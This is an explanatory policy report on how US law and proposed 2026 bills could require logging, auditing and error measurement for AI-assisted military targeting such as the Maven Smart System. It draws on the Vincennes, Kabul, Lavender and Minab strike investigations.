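# Legal requirements for logging, auditing and measuring AI-assisted targeting in military procurement

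## How armed forces use AI in targeting, and what accountability requires

Targeting is the work of choosing what to attack and with what. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as any "entity or object considered for possible engagement or other actions", which can mean a bridge, a person, a radar or a computer network. Over the past decade armed forces have begun to buy software that does part of this work. It picks objects out of drone video, ranks them and proposes weapons to use against them. Legislators are now considering whether to require forces that buy such software to record how they use it, measure how well it performs and report its failures. The requirements they can sensibly set depend on which steps the software has taken over from people.

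### One strike, from sensor to damage assessment

Suppose a drone films a long truck parked beside a warehouse, and the truck may be a missile launcher. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes how US forces would handle it. Planners use deliberate targeting for targets they know about early enough to schedule, and dynamic targeting for those they learn of too late to schedule. Because the truck may drive off within the hour, they would use dynamic targeting, which has six steps called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

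Analysts used to find targets by watching the video. Now a computer-vision model, which is software trained to recognise objects in images, can draw a box around the truck and label it. A user accepts the label with a few clicks, and the truck enters a workflow as a target nomination, which is a proposal by a person or software to consider an object or person for attack. US doctrine also uses "nomination" for a later step, when a unit puts forward targets that have already passed review, so anyone drafting a bill that uses the word has to choose between the two meanings. Staff should then open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal information about the target. Because the folder is about the truck, it is a poor substitute for a record of what the software proposed and how people responded.

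To fix and track the truck, staff point other sensors at it, confirm what it is and where it is, and keep it in view. Software helps by showing many sensor feeds on one map.

Most of the review happens in the step that doctrine calls "target". Operations staff validate the truck by checking that attacking it would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may fire. They also check the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property. The law forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, makes that judgment with advice from a military lawyer. The Joint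 Chiefs do not allow a casualty estimate alone to settle it, and if the concern about collateral damage exceeds the regional command's criteria, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. AI is used in this step too, to rank the available aircraft and weapons and to draft courses of action.

Once the commander approves, the order goes to a crew or a battery, which carries out the attack. Sensors then record the result, and the first damage assessment confirms that the weapon hit and estimates what it destroyed. This assessment can correctly report a direct hit on the truck even if the truck was carrying water. What a target really was, as someone later establishes independently of the system, is called ground truth, and finding it out usually takes a separate inquiry.

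These steps can happen quickly. According to the Joint Chiefs, an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost at once, with a much shorter approval process, and staff may know less about a dynamic target than about a planned one. The fastest strikes are therefore likely to produce the least documentation, which matters for AI because its main benefit is speed.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

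The software in this strike was a decision-support system, because a person chose the truck. Such systems find, rank or recommend targets or plans for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) gives the example of drones that identify military installations and fire on them without waiting for confirmation. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, as a homing missile does.

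Policy has focused on weapons, and the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) reserves the strictest review in its Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, for autonomous ones. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed similar governance for planning and targeting software, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the software might need it because conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another, whereas a model's route to a recommendation is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wants oversight but expects it will be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

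The distinction between AI that advises and AI that selects targets is clearer in formal rules than in operations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) separates tools that improve a commander's view of the battlefield from tools that suggest what to do, and places Project Maven, the programme behind the main US system, in the second group. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion within seconds still formally makes the decision. Evidence is needed to show whether the review is a meaningful check. One indicator is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers reject or change, though a low rate may mean either that the software is good or that reviewers are not checking carefully.

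### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the largest public example of such software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over and remains the main contractor.

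Maven has since grown from an object detector into a system for running most of a strike. Users see drone video, satellite imagery, radar and reports on one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A user can select a detected object, compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft that might strike it, order the attack and watch the effect. Users can also query the data and get suggested courses of action through large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

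Its use has spread quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, was using Maven by March 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Between January and September, during the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Stanley. "Helped" does not specify how many of those targets the software first detected and how many it only displayed on its map. NATO allies also use the system, and Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

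Sources differ on who owns Maven. Toh writes that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the Army. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) likewise announced a licence from Palantir. But Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) quotes an October 2026 message in which Marine Corps officials called Maven a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform" containing data that the department owns. The officials may have meant the installed system, and Toh the underlying product. For a record-keeping duty, the label matters less than whether the logs count as the department's data or as part of the company's product.

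Responsibility for Maven within the Pentagon has also shifted. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, produced the computer-vision models, while the chief digital and AI office paid for licences and managed the text functions. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a March 2026 memo in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight to pass to the AI office and Maven to become a programme of record, a formal programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. He promised "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

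Almost all the public evidence of Maven's value is about speed and staffing. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that used more than 2,000. CSIS also says that users can decide faster without losing rigour or quality of judgment, but it gives no error rates to support this. A cell of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake or remember how it happened.

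### Logging, auditing, measuring and reporting

Suppose now that the truck was a water tanker and that the strike killed its driver.

A log is a system's automatic, time-stamped record of events. In this case it might contain three entries: the software labelled the truck a launcher at 14:02, an operator accepted the label eleven seconds later, and the commander approved the strike at 14:20. These entries are accurate, but they don't show why the operator or the commander believed the label.

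An auditor explains a decision by following the audit trail, the linked records that let a reviewer reconstruct it from data to outcome. The auditor might discover that the "second source" confirming the launcher was an analyst's note that relied on the software's own label. That would explain one death, but it wouldn't show how often the same thing happens.

Measuring how often a targeting system is wrong requires comparing its labels with ground truth over many cases. The comparison might show, for example, that one in twelve objects labelled "launcher" is a tanker. A defined measure of how a system or its human reviewers perform becomes an accountability metric only when it is reported to someone who can act on it, such as an official who can restrict the software or a committee that can withhold money.

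Accountability requires both logs of individual decisions and a measured error rate. If nobody counts errors, a unit with perfect logs could repeat the same mistake for a year. A ministry that publishes its error rate every month might still be unable to tell a victim's family what happened, because the rate contains no details of individual cases.

### Who answers for a strike

Holding someone accountable means being able to demand an explanation from them and attach consequences to it. At least five parties to the tanker strike could face that demand, and a single record will not be enough to hold all of them accountable.

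The record has to show the label, any confidence score and any warning that the operator saw on the screen, how much time the operator had, and how the operator responded. It can clear an operator as well as condemn one, because a person who had ten seconds and saw no sign of doubt is in a different position from one who dismissed an alert.

The Air Force treats targeting as a command function, so the commander is accountable for approving a strike. The legality of that decision depends on the circumstances at the time. A reviewer therefore needs the target folder, the collateral-damage estimate and the legal advice as they stood when the commander approved the strike, and needs to know whether anyone had told the commander how often the software was wrong.

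The programme office buys and maintains the system, and chose to field it. Its part of the record is the test results, the version in use on the day, the faults it already knew about and the warnings it sent to units. The contractor is accountable for whether the software met its specification. To judge that, investigators must be able to tell a defect in the product from outdated government data, misuse or a fault in another supplier's component. Maven could have such a component fault, because Palantir integrates detection and language models from other sources.

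A minister, or in the United States the Secretary of Defense, rarely reviews individual strikes, except for sensitive cases referred upward under doctrine. A legislature can therefore ask the minister how many errors occurred across strikes, what kind they were, when the minister learned of them and what the minister then did. Answering these questions requires aggregate measures and dated reports.

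With so many parties involved, each can blame another. Drinkall describes this worry as a "responsibility gap", a term that goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. The gap arises when people and machines share work in a way that obscures who is responsible for the result. Good records close the part of the gap that comes from not knowing who did what, but they cannot help where nobody had a duty to check the label.

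### How a legislature reaches a weapons programme

A legislature can create such duties, but several steps separate the law from the operator who uses the system. In the United States, Congress usually acts through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each write a version, the two chambers agree on a common text, and the President signs it. A separate appropriations act supplies the money, and Congress can attach conditions to the funds or withhold some of them. The defence department then turns the statute into internal directives and purchasing rules, chiefly the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement (FAR and DFARS), which set the standard clauses of US contracts. A duty normally binds the company when contracting officers put the relevant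 clauses into its contract.

Toh describes two sections of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 that differ in how much they depend on contractors. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, why, and how long it expects the waiver to last. The Pentagon can do this without a contractor's cooperation. Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate how their AI performs, on criteria as broad as "efficacy" and "fairness", and calls for model contract terms on technical data rights. Congress did not require the agencies to use those terms, so whether a vendor has to accept them depends on how hard each agency bargains.

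## What past strike investigations show about records

These duties rest on the assumption that better records lead to accountability, but the evidence from past strikes is mixed. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and after a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, US investigators had detailed recordings, and the Pentagon published the investigators' main findings. In two later cases, Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza and the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, the armed forces have not released the important records, and AI's role is disputed.

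### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar tracking to weapons control. The crew had about seven minutes between the aircraft's take-off and the launch of the missiles. Aegis displayed the aircraft to them, and the captain decided to fire.

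Several crew members remembered an aircraft descending towards them and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. One reported a military identification code. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters the same day that the plane had been descending outside the commercial air corridor. But Aegis had recorded its radar tracks and the crew's console actions on tape. From this data, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators found that the airliner had climbed steadily inside its corridor while transmitting a civilian code. It was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired its missiles.

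The tapes could not show why trained people had misread a correct display. Fogarty relied on interviews for that, and he suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had played a large part.

The Pentagon published an edited version of his report within seven weeks, correcting its own chairman. But the published report left out that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. Crowe confirmed this only in 1992, after journalists at Newsweek and ABC News had worked it out. The Navy began a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress. It disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

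### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and then destroyed it in the courtyard of a house. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. No public evidence suggests that AI proposed the target, but few mistaken strikes have produced so much video.

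The Pentagon first said that it had prevented an attack by Islamic State, and General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "righteous strike". The New York Times obtained security camera footage from Ahmadi's office that showed him and his colleagues loading containers of water into the car. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week after the newspaper published the footage.

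Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the drone video and interviewed the people involved. He concluded that they had been expecting an attacker in a white Toyota and had interpreted a day of ordinary errands to fit that expectation. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. In December 2021, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish no one.

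The New York Times obtained much of the file only through a lawsuit. The records showed that military analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, 19 days before the public admission.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the software right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved its lists for use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Two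 said that the army also accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

If both figures are right and the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Nobody outside the army can say how many of them it attacked.

The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently.

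Both accounts describe software that combines intelligence about individuals, followed by a human check, but they differ on whether the check was real. A time-stamped log of reviews could largely settle this, because a median of 20 seconds per name would be hard to reconcile with independent examination. No outside investigator has reported seeing such a log, or the sample behind the 90 per cent figure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Lavender among systems that classify people and refers to the organisation's earlier research on four Israeli digital tools, which in its view rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This research supports a general concern about such tools but does not confirm the officers' figures, which remain allegations.

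### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156, including more than 120 children, while Iranian authorities have given totals of up to about 180.

Outsiders established much about the Iran school strike within days. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* used commercial images to show that the strike also damaged a clinic and other buildings, in what appeared to be a precision attack on the neighbouring military complex. The school building was once part of that complex, a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and a visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that the fence between them was built between 2013 and 2016. President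 Trump blamed Iran. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces that claim to an early US assessment that officials dismissed almost at once. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two officials as saying that, by 11 March, the military's own preliminary finding was that the United States had fired the missile.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day (Associated Press report in Naharnet, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). YAC News, a campaigning outlet, reports that the mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" (*UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes*, 2026). This conclusion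 rules out a stray missile but leaves open whether the planners knew that they were aiming at a school.

Their reasons are known mostly from leaks, which agree that old intelligence was at least part of the cause. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised press reports that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but noted them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The most damaging claim is in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report in which sources said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence, for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start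 of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. These sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their claims. Trump conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible".

There is much less evidence that AI played a role. Senior officials have said that Maven helped identify priority targets during the campaign (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to The Decoder, Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this shows that either system proposed the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and pointed to human error, and Central Command declined to comment on AI, according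 to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Software may plausibly have contributed less directly, by producing targets faster than people could re-check old files, but nobody has published evidence for this.

The official inquiry has stalled. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One US official said an independent investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said both could have gone ahead together. The general in charge of that investigation reportedly submitted a version in April, and Central Command kept it. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October the Pentagon was planning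 to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

### Whether records change outcomes

Sceptics of a recording duty can point out that the military punished nobody after the Vincennes shootdown and the Kabul strike, the cases with the best records. This is partly because investigators judge commanders on what they reasonably believed at the time, so a full record of a sincere mistake tends to clear the people who made it. Better logs would not change the legal limits on compensation either. The US Foreign Claims Act, which lets foreigners seek compensation for harm caused by American forces, excludes claims arising from combat, and condolence payments are at the military's discretion.

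Discipline sometimes follows a strike investigation. After a US gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. A legislature that wants to make punishment or compensation more common would still have to legislate for them directly.

Supporters of recording reply that it corrects false accounts. The Vincennes tapes are their best example, because the crew members who described a diving aircraft probably believed what they said, and interviews alone might have confirmed the false account. The Kabul and Minab strikes are weaker support. The military already had the drone video from Kabul, but film from a charity's security cameras forced the admission. At Minab the internal assessments were right within a week, but four months later the president still said that there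 might never be "a conclusive report". A record corrects the public account only if someone willing to publish it can get it, so access to investigation files matters as much as their contents.

Records can also reveal recurring faults. Fogarty and Said, writing 33 years apart, described much the same failure, in which people who expected an attack read the evidence as confirming one. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, raise a related worry about AI. Someone has to compare cases to see such a pattern, and whoever acts on it needs lasting authority. In 2022, after the Kabul strike and press investigations of other strikes, Austin adopted a department-wide plan to reduce and track civilian harm. By 2025 US media were reporting that the Pentagon intended to close the offices responsible for it.

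The case for learning from records is strongest during a war. Cohen's sources said that the interviews about Minab could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes, but that Central Command let only a handful of officers see them. If planners had bypassed the same warnings for other targets, a prompt search of the logs could have identified those targets for re-checking before the next attack. Preventing repeated mistakes doesn't depend on punishing anyone, and it justifies a logging mandate better than the hope that logs will bring more prosecutions.

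### What the investigations could not answer

It can take years to learn whether software helped to find a target. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, an American attack on a vehicle killed two farm labourers and maimed a third. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, but this became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified. The public also does not know whether a person, an old database entry or a model's suggestion first put the Minab school on the target list.

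It is also unclear what the reviewers saw and did. According to The New York Times, people briefed on the Minab inquiry did not yet know who had failed to verify the data. If the reports of bypassed alerts are accurate, investigators need to find out which alert appeared for the school, who dismissed it, what reason they gave and whether the commander who approved the strike learned of it. For Lavender, investigators would need to know how long each review lasted, what evidence the analyst opened and how often analysts removed a name.

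A third gap concerns error rates. The only figure for Lavender comes from a single reported sample, with no account of how the checkers decided who was a militant or whether anyone repeated the check later in the war. The equivalent figures for Minab would be how many approved targets rested on intelligence as old as that used for the school, and how many of those were misidentified. The Pentagon has published neither figure, and it has not said whether it re-checked the remaining targets after learning that it had hit a school.

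## Duties in force and bills proposed

Congress has not yet imposed a general duty to record and measure AI-assisted targeting. The US rules in force mostly govern how the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons. In June 2026 several senators proposed requiring the armed forces to keep targeting records and report incidents, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put some of those ideas into its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Negotiators released a common House and Senate text on 8 December 2026. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) still described it as a compromise bill a day later, so it was not yet law.

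### The rules in force

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The directive relies mainly on approvals. Three senior officials review an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon begins formal development, and three review it again before troops receive it. They look at whether people can control the weapon, how the programme has tested it and whether lawyers have cleared it. Several kinds of weapon do not need these reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the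 reviews when the military need is urgent.

Designers must use technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. This requirement is weaker than a duty to keep logs, because an engineer may be able to explain how a drone's software recognises a missile launcher without having a record of what it recognised during a given strike.

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still treated the 2023 version as current, while the House Armed Services Committee was working on a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". Since the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has had to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so a legislator who wants to amend the policy can ask those committees which version applies.

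The directive is about weapons, but the department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted on 24 February 2020, also cover decision-support systems. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", which means that the people responsible for it understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. It does not specify which events to record, how long to keep the records or who should receive the results. In June 2022 the department published a strategy for putting the principles into practice. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would still order the chief digital and AI officer to turn the principles and the strategy into "concrete, testable requirements".

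Congress has added reporting duties in successive annual defense acts. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the next year's act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers of the directive. Both duties concern approvals, and neither requires the Pentagon to report error rates. They also don't cover most of what Maven does. Because Maven is not a weapon, the Pentagon could extend it to every combatant command without needing a waiver, and so without sending Congress a waiver notice.

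Section 1533 of the same act comes closest to a duty to measure. It sets up a team from across the department, under the chief digital and AI officer, to write a common framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework is due by June 2027 and must cover performance, testing and security. The act leaves the standards to the team, so nobody can yet tell how demanding they will be.

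Assessing a model is also different from measuring how it performs in the field. A detection model might pass its assessment and then get worse over six months because enemy crews had started parking launchers under tarpaulins, and only results from real operations would reveal that. In the FY 2026 NDAA, Congress mostly asked for future rules. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the act creates groups to develop frameworks, standards and strategies, sets up pilot programmes and encourages the use of commercial AI.

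Some older duties apply whether or not software was involved. The Pentagon's law-of-war policy, for example, requires personnel to report suspected violations. But an honest misidentification, like the one in Kabul, may not violate any law, so the policy may not require anyone to report errors that a buyer of targeting software needs to know about.

### The Senate bills of June 2026

The AWARE Act of 2024, an earlier bill on accountability for AI weapons, lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025. The 2026 proposals were better timed. Senators introduced four of them between 2 and 8 June, just before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished writing its defence bill on 10 June. Few stand-alone defence bills pass, so their sponsors often write text that the committee can borrow.

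**Gillibrand's bill (S. 4656).** Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. It would mainly require senior approval, and notice to Congress, for the military's riskiest uses of AI. The bill expressly counts "target recommendation for lethal operations" among them, so it would cover Maven as well as weapons. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to find in writing that the department had tested the application, reviewed its legality, documented its known failures and set up logging.

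Gillibrand's bill requires notice for the first deployment of each *category* of application. If the Pentagon treated all target recommendation as one category, it could replace the underlying model several times after notifying the committees just once.

The bill is far stricter than current policy on autonomous weapons. The directive exempts listed types of weapon from senior review. Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon buy or use only the autonomous weapons on a similar list, and only with a certificate from the Secretary of Defense. For any other autonomous weapon, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. At present the Pentagon approves a weapon and Congress learns of it later. The bill would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons and restrict how AI is used to analyse people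 in the United States. A senator who supports the logging duty might still vote against the bill because of these bans.

**Kelly's bill (S. 4682).** Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, followed on 4 June with the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It is meant to ensure that a person can understand, supervise and stop a weapon's use of force. The Pentagon would have to keep targeting records, collect reports of failures and near misses in one place, and publish test standards for the AI in autonomous weapons. Before the Pentagon could field any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision, the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office tests weapons under realistic conditions, would have to certify it.

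The Kelly bill qualifies many of these duties. The design rules, including the one on records, apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the rules on supervising and stopping a weapon apply only "when appropriate given system design". The second phrase makes sense for missiles that nobody can call back after launch, but it could also let a manufacturer escape the duty by designing a weapon that nobody can stop. The bill does not state who decides whether a weapon's design justifies an exception.

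The same bill would create an office in the Pentagon to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. Unlike the offices responsible for Lloyd Austin's 2022 plan, Kelly's would be established by law, so the Secretary could not simply abolish it. The Secretary would still choose its head, and a later budget could leave it with very few staff.

Senator Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the HALO Act (S. 4697) on 8 June to write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and tighten its requirements. The bill's two rounds of senior review closely follow the directive's. The directive requires a control screen that operators can understand, and the bill adds "secure logging to enable traceability". It would also make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target.

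Schiff also tries to protect the ethical principles from later changes. The bill defines them as they stood on 1 January 2025, nineteen days before Donald Trump returned to office. The Pentagon could still revise them if it published the new text at least 30 days before it took effect, but weapons under the act would have to meet the older principles. This safeguard is simple, and drafters of other bills could copy it wherever a law relies on a department's own policy.

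The HALO Act would require more reporting on results than the other two bills. Twice a year the Secretary would report to Congress on significant uses of AI in operations and assess how well each system and its human oversight had worked. The reports would go to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees, but not to the appropriations committees, which control funding. The bill also exempts systems that are not weapons from most of its design and review rules. This exemption may cover Maven, whose performance Congress has the most reason to ask about.

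The proposals compare as follows. The last row is the Senate committee's version of the defence bill, as the Arms Control Association describes it.

| Proposal | Logs or records | Performance measures | Incident reports | Contract clause | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Yes, as a condition of approval | Testing and monitoring, but no named measures | From contractors to the Pentagon, then to Congress | Yes | None |
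| Kelly, S. 4682 | Yes, where practicable | Public test benchmarks | Central repository, with briefings to Congress | No | None, though some weapons need a certificate |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Yes | Test benchmarks and after-action assessments | Central repository, with reports to Congress | No | No fines, but non-compliant systems must stop |
| Senate committee, fiscal year 2027 | Yes | Testing criteria | Central repository | None described | None described |

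All four proposals would produce records, but none would require a unit to report how often its software is wrong or how often its reviewers reject a recommendation. Kelly's and Schiff's come closest, because both call for benchmarks of how well people and machines perform together, but those benchmarks are for testing. The only contract clause, Gillibrand's, mostly covers security problems, such as stolen or tampered models, and dangerous behaviour by the model. A contractor might reasonably conclude that mistaking a water tanker for a launcher is an ordinary error that the clause does not require it to report.

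Kelly would have the testing director's office certify weapons and publish standards. Schiff would have it run the incident repository, approve test plans and set the rules for collecting data after a weapon enters service. Yet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress imposes these duties without restoring the office, new weapons will either wait a long time for certificates or, as seems more likely in wartime, get them after a superficial check.

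Senator Elissa Slotkin has also made a proposal, according to the Arms Control Association, and Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs have a bill in the House. The bills by Gillibrand, Kelly and Schiff all went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

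The most important text in the Senate was a bill that Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defence budget. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted the bill into the draft NDAA within days. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee also took substantial parts of Kelly's proposal. This is why *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), a local report from Kelly's home state, credits him with adding the provision on human authority. The committee sent the draft NDAA to the full Senate as S. 4784 in mid-June.

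In its framework, the committee tries to make the directive's phrase about human judgment more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of its target selection data and logic. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid AI from deciding on a nuclear launch but not from helping to choose the targets, which Gillibrand also wanted to ban. Its limits on domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

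The committee largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and wants the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary promotes a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The compromise seems to be that the military can use more autonomy in its weapons but must keep better records of it. That probably explains why a Republican-led committee approved a Democratic text, and it may be the only kind of mandate that can pass while the United States is at war.

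These duties are easier to remove from a directive than from a law. A new secretary can drop a directive's record-keeping rule with a memo, but only Congress can repeal a law. Bill Bender's objection that restrictions are hard to loosen is stronger against limits on what a system may do than against record-keeping rules, because logs are still needed when models improve. Since the details of the logs will change, Congress could put the duty to keep them in law and leave the details to regulations.

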